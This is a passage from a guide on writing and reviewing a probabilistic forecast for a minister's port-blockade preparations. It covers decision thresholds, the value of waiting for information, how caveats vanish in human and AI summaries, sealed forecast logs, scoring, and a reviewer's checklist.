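The first draft's one real advantage is that it takes twenty seconds to read. A minister who has only twenty seconds can still get the right number from the second draft by reading its title and estimate.

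### When preparing pays

Preparing costs 30 million whatever happens. Not preparing costs 200 million if a blockade comes and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of a blockade, preparing is cheaper on average when

*p* × 200 million > 30 million, or *p* > 30/200 = 15 per cent

At 20 per cent, the expected loss from doing nothing is 40 million, so preparing saves 10 million on average. But the range of 10 to 35 per cent extends to both sides of the threshold. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 20 million and preparing loses 10 million on average, while at 35 per cent it saves 40 million.

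A minister who can't wait should therefore prepare, which is also the recommendation in the first draft. The drafts differ on whether it is worth finding out more. News strong enough to move an estimate from 20 to 10 per cent would move one of 62 per cent only to about 42, still far above the threshold, so a minister who believed the first draft would see no point in asking the ally about escorts.

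The 15 per cent threshold is only as reliable as the two sums of money used to calculate it. If preparations would avert only 150 million of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, the same as the estimated probability. If the ministry could resell the fuel it didn't need, preparing would cost less and the threshold would fall. An advisor should therefore spend at least a day checking these sums if it has spent weeks estimating the probability.

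### What waiting for news is worth

The advisor estimates a 0.6 chance that the news will be reassuring and a 0.4 chance that it will be alarming. The minister could wait for the news and then choose the cheaper option.

| News | Chance of this news | Chance of a blockade afterwards | Cheaper choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 0.6 | 10% | Don't prepare | 20 million |
| Alarming | 0.4 | 35% | Prepare | 30 million |

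The average cost of waiting and then choosing is

0.6 × 20 million + 0.4 × 30 million = 24 million

Preparing now costs 30 million, so the news is worth 6 million before any cost of delay. All of that value comes from the case where the news is reassuring and the minister saves 10 million by not preparing. Alarming news is worth nothing here, because the minister would have prepared anyway.

This is also the most the ministry should pay for the news. A few calls to the ally are obviously worthwhile, but an 8 million surveillance operation that revealed no more than the ally's answer would not be. Even perfect foresight would be worth only 24 million, because the government would then spend the 30 million only in the one case in five when a blockade was coming, for an average cost of 6 million instead of 30 million.

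The figure of 6 million depends on several assumptions. The news has only two possible results, preparations cost the same and work as well later on, and no blockade starts in the meantime. The last of these is the most doubtful. Suppose the ally takes three weeks to answer and the risk is even across the 180 days. If the news is going to be alarming, the chance of a blockade in those three weeks is 35% × 21/180, or about 4.1 per cent. The government would then lose 200 million when it could have spent 30 million, which is 170 million worse. On average, the delay costs

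0.4 × 0.041 × 170 million ≈ 2.8 million

Waiting three weeks is therefore still worth about 3 million. If the ally needed 45 days, the delay would cancel the gain. The minister might do better with a middle course, such as reserving berths at the smaller port now and buying the fuel after the ally answers.

### Keep the recommendation on a separate sheet

The advisor should put this arithmetic, and any recommendation, on a different page from the forecast. If they are in the same paragraph, an official who wants the preparations to go ahead has a reason to raise the 20 per cent slightly, and someone who opposes the spending has a reason to attack the forecast instead of arguing about the money. Separate pages also let the ministry reuse the forecast for a decision with a different threshold, such as whether to send a naval patrol.

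The options sheet should show which judgements belong to the minister. The calculation above counts only financial losses, but a blockade could also leave hospitals short of medicine. Forecasting can't settle how much that matters, so the minister has to decide. If the minister considered it as bad as losing another 100 million, the threshold would fall to 30/300, or 10 per cent, and preparing would be worthwhile at any probability above the bottom of the range.

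The minister also has to decide how much extra to pay to avoid a disaster. A rich state could treat 200 million as one loss among many and go by the averages, whereas a small one might sensibly buy protection that costs more than it saves on average. The minister must also consider what else the 30 million could buy and who should bear the loss if the money runs out. The advisor should try to work out whether visible preparations would provoke or deter the neighbour, since that is a factual question.

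A minister may also reasonably ask for a recommendation, and the advisor can give a conditional one: "If you want the lowest average cost, wait up to three weeks for the ally's answer. If you can't wait, prepare now. If you give extra weight to medicine shortages, the case for preparing now is stronger." The sheet should list partial measures as well as the two extremes, and the advisor should ask the ministry's staff what is missing.

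### How caveats disappear on the way up

In autumn 2002 the American and British governments each published a document based on secret assessments of Iraq's weapons. Both documents left out doubts that the assessments contained.

Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two American versions. The public version dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which presented opinions as facts. It also left out the box that gave confidence levels, and used phrases such as "most analysts believe" where whole agencies had dissented. Some omissions, though, arguably made it less alarming.

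Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had written one of its assessments for military planners, who needed to prepare for the worst. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) quotes an earlier official review, which found that the government's public dossier had shortened these precautionary judgements and dropped their caveats. The assessment stated that chemical and biological munitions "could be" with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes, but the dossier stated that some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes". Before publication, a chemical weapons expert on the defence intelligence staff had objected that the claim came from a single source. After the war, the intelligence service withdrew the report on which the claim was based.

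Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the committee, told the Inquiry that nobody had deliberately left out the limits of the intelligence. He thought the omission might have happened because the dossier opened with a summary of judgements alone. This may not be the whole story, since the government wanted the dossier to win support for its policy, but it is still a useful warning to the port advisor of how honest people could lose a caveat by following a template.

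Summaries of summaries can distort important facts even when nobody is promoting a policy. In an experiment with people, *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) found that repeated summarising did the most harm to a study's essential facts, its outcomes and conclusions, while less important details became more prominent. Investigators of the space shuttle Columbia accident found a similar failure at NASA. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, they listed information "overlooked or dropped from briefings" among the missing signals in both the Columbia and Challenger accidents.

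AI systems may now do much of this summarising. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story along chains of 100 AI relays, each told to share the important parts with the next. About 9 of the story's 26 details survived, always including the name of the city and usually the sums of money. Half of the hedges disappeared after a single step, and percentages typically lasted one to three steps. A ministry's chain is much shorter than 100 steps, but three would typically be enough to lose the percentages and many of the hedges. If the port briefing fared the same way, the minister would hear about the port and the 200 million, but not about the 20 per cent or the low confidence.

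Readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. A minister might therefore trust the degraded version of a briefing more than the original.

The evidence is less clear on whether AI systems always make a text sound surer. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten texts that ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and all ten drifted towards the same moderate tone, so the overconfident ones became milder. This would still be a problem for the minister, because a shaky forecast and a solid one would end up sounding alike.

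Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested single rewrites of sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Five models changed the expressed certainty in 30 to 49 per cent of cases on average, and most of them raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On medical sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20 per cent of cases after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. Human journalists changed the certainty of the scientific findings in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 44 to 75 per cent for the models when they wrote in a news style, although the journalists worked under different conditions.

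A language model did the judging in that study. It matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did, but people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so the percentages are approximate.

Hospital notes are closer to a ministry's briefings, because the next reader has to act on them. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise clinical notes for the next clinician. Of the findings included in a summary, only 43 to 46 per cent kept their original level of certainty, and around two in five became definite statements. For example, "possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". These figures are rough, because a program had labelled the original notes, and reviewers who checked a sample of its labels found about 82 per cent correct.

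A summary can just as easily omit the limits on a finding's scope. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, three of the ten models overgeneralised the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. For the port, the same mistake would be to shorten "the simulated neighbour often imposed a blockade" to "the neighbour often imposes blockades".

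All of these models are now out of date. Larger versions were not consistently better within the model families that Belem and colleagues tested, so a ministry shouldn't assume the next upgrade will solve the problem.

### Fix the range and the confidence to the headline

Telling the model to keep the caveats helps, but not enough. In the hospital test, this instruction raised the share of findings that kept their level of certainty to between 56 and 63 per cent. Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve certainty stopped them from leaning towards overconfidence, but about 40 per cent of the rewrites still raised or lowered the certainty.

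Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain why this happens between AI programs. One program may have several plausible answers, but it passes on only the one it selected. The next program receives a well-formed result and builds on it. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*, and they want to require every handover to include the uncertainty. They would prefer to pass on some of the first model's internal state. In a small test, that state held more information about the model's uncertainty than a score or a written comment did. Ministers can't read a model's internal state, and Shi and colleagues accept that people need a readable summary too.

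For the port, the advisor can treat the estimate and confidence paragraphs as a fixed block. A program copies the block word for word into every later version, and people or language models write only the text around it. The range is in the same sentence as the 20 per cent, so anyone dropping the range has to rewrite the sentence. The confidence rating and its reasons follow immediately in separate sentences, as the American standards require.

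British intelligence assessments began to include something similar after 2004. Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that the front page, which carries the key judgements, now also has a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, so ministers who read only that page see the caveats. He did not say what effect the box had, so the case for it rests on common sense and on the damage done when assessments lacked one.

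The ministry should also compare the final version with the original before it reaches the minister. A program can check the numbers and the deadline, but a person or a second model has to check the wording. A second model may do this better than the model that wrote the summary. When Du and colleagues showed one model a phrase from a note and asked how much certainty the phrase expressed, it chose the right one of five levels 78 per cent of the time. The same model lost many hedges when its task was to write something short.

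The simplest protection is to have fewer summaries. A one-page briefing can go to the minister as it is. If the cabinet needs two lines, the forecaster should write them. The page should also state which decision it was written for, because someone could otherwise later use a forecast prepared for a decision about fuel stocks to argue for sending warships.

### Keep a dated log

On 1 March the advisor saves the question, the definition of a blockade, the unrounded estimate of 20.3 per cent, the evidence and the versions of the models it used. Ambiguous wording can change the estimate. When Alexander asked a human superforecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, the answer ranged from 5 to 10 per cent depending on how one read the question. If the ministry waits until August to decide whether a week of slow inspections counts as a blockade, people will argue for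 the reading that makes them look right.

A log is useful only if nobody can alter it afterwards. Foresight (2026), a journal for forecasting practitioners, describes a method by Vijay Jyotish called Seal and Score. The forecaster runs the text through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and records it in Bitcoin's public list of transactions. Changing a single word of the text would change the hash. The hash doesn't reveal the text, so a ministry could use this method even for secret forecasts. A register held by another department would also work.

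A forecaster could abuse sealing by sealing one forecast of a blockade and another of no blockade, then revealing only the one that came true. So the log has to list every forecast, including those nobody asked about again. A company that claims to have predicted an invasion almost to the day should be able to produce such a list.

The advisor should also write its rules for updating before any news arrives:

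- *Rerun the forecasts every week.* This is cheap. An AI forecast with 212 sources took five minutes and cost Alexander $8, so at that price five forecasts a week for 26 weeks would cost about $1,000.
- *Ignore noise.* The advisor can run the forecasters several times on the same file on the first day to see how much their answers vary. A later change of that size, without new evidence, is no reason to revise the estimate.
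- *Keep to the announced effects.* The briefing states that a promise of escorts would lower the estimate towards 10 per cent. If the promise comes and the estimate stays at 20, the advisor owes an explanation.
- *Allow for time.* If the risk is steady and nothing has happened by day 90, the chance of a blockade in the remaining 90 days is only about 11 per cent. The chance over the next 180 days would still be 20, so each update has to state its end date.
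- *Alert the minister when it matters.* An estimate that falls from 17 to 14 per cent has crossed the threshold for preparing, while a rise from 25 to 30 changes nothing about the decision.

Improvements to the forecasting system also need care. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting bots for *Programming Prescience* and found that they often added complexity that didn't help and tested their bots piecemeal. If the port advisor switches to a new model in May, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, so that people can tell whether a change in the estimate came from the neighbour's behaviour or from the new model.

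### Score the forecast and review the reasoning

On 28 August the forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.04 if there was no blockade and 0.64 if there was one. Either result is some evidence about whether 20 per cent was right, but only weak evidence.

Suppose a colleague had defended the figure of 62 per cent against the advisor's 20 per cent. A blockade is 0.62/0.20, or about 3.1, times as likely under the colleague's forecast as under the advisor's. The absence of a blockade is 0.80/0.38, or about 2.1, times as likely under the advisor's. A sensible observer would shift a little towards whichever forecaster the outcome favoured and wait for more cases.

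The advisor can also forecast smaller events within the same six months, such as whether the ally will promise escorts by 22 March or whether insurers will raise their rates in April. Scoring ten such forecasts would show more about how well the advisor understands this dispute than scoring the blockade forecast alone. One misjudgement of the neighbour could make several of them wrong, though, so they are not ten independent tests.

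If the minister prepares openly and no blockade follows, the preparations may have deterred the neighbour. The 20 per cent forecast assumed no preparations, so this outcome doesn't test it. The ministry should log it as untested and score only a forecast that assumed open preparations, if the advisor made one.

The minister's choice needs a separate review. If the ally promised escorts and the estimate fell to 10 per cent, saving the money was reasonable even if a blockade came. If the minister spent the 30 million because of the figure of 62 and a blockade came, the decision was lucky. People who know the outcome find it hard to judge a decision fairly, so the ministry can hold the first review in May, before anyone knows whether a blockade will come. Someone outside the team can then check whether the 40 crises were well chosen, whether the sources have proved reliable and whether the updates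 followed the rules.

The August review can concentrate on what the advisor missed. If a blockade came by a route nobody had described, that finding is more useful than the score.

The log should also record when people overruled the forecast and why. Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which Alexander's own movement was backing. Their estimates were 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question, and admits to having rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with a cherished view. The reason may well have been sound. But if a minister calls the advisor "unsuited to this kind of question" only when its forecast is unwelcome, a few years of dated entries would show the pattern.

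For AI systems that recommend targets, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named individual in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement, and they want records that others can audit. A forecast about a port needs less formal procedure, but one named official should still be accountable for it.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who has ten minutes before the briefing goes to the minister can look for these warning signs.

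Send the briefing back if:

- the probability is really a count of simulation runs
- two people could disagree on the deadline about whether the event had happened
- a claim that moves the estimate can be traced only to a language model
- the final version sounds surer than the original, or nobody has compared them
- the estimate changed after the forecasters learned what the minister wanted
- the forecast and the recommendation are in the same paragraph.

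Ask for a correction if:

- the title announces a conclusion
- the estimate has a decimal place or lacks a range
- the only margin of error comes from the number of runs
- the confidence rating has no reason, or a reason that would fit any forecast
- several AI forecasts from the same file appear as independent confirmation
- the track record leaves out the misses, or comes from another kind of question and the briefing doesn't mention it
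- the page tells one vivid story and none in which the event doesn't happen
- the opposing case contains no fact that would change the estimate
- no future event would change the estimate either
- the cost figures behind the threshold have no source
- the page has no date for the next update, or no name on it.
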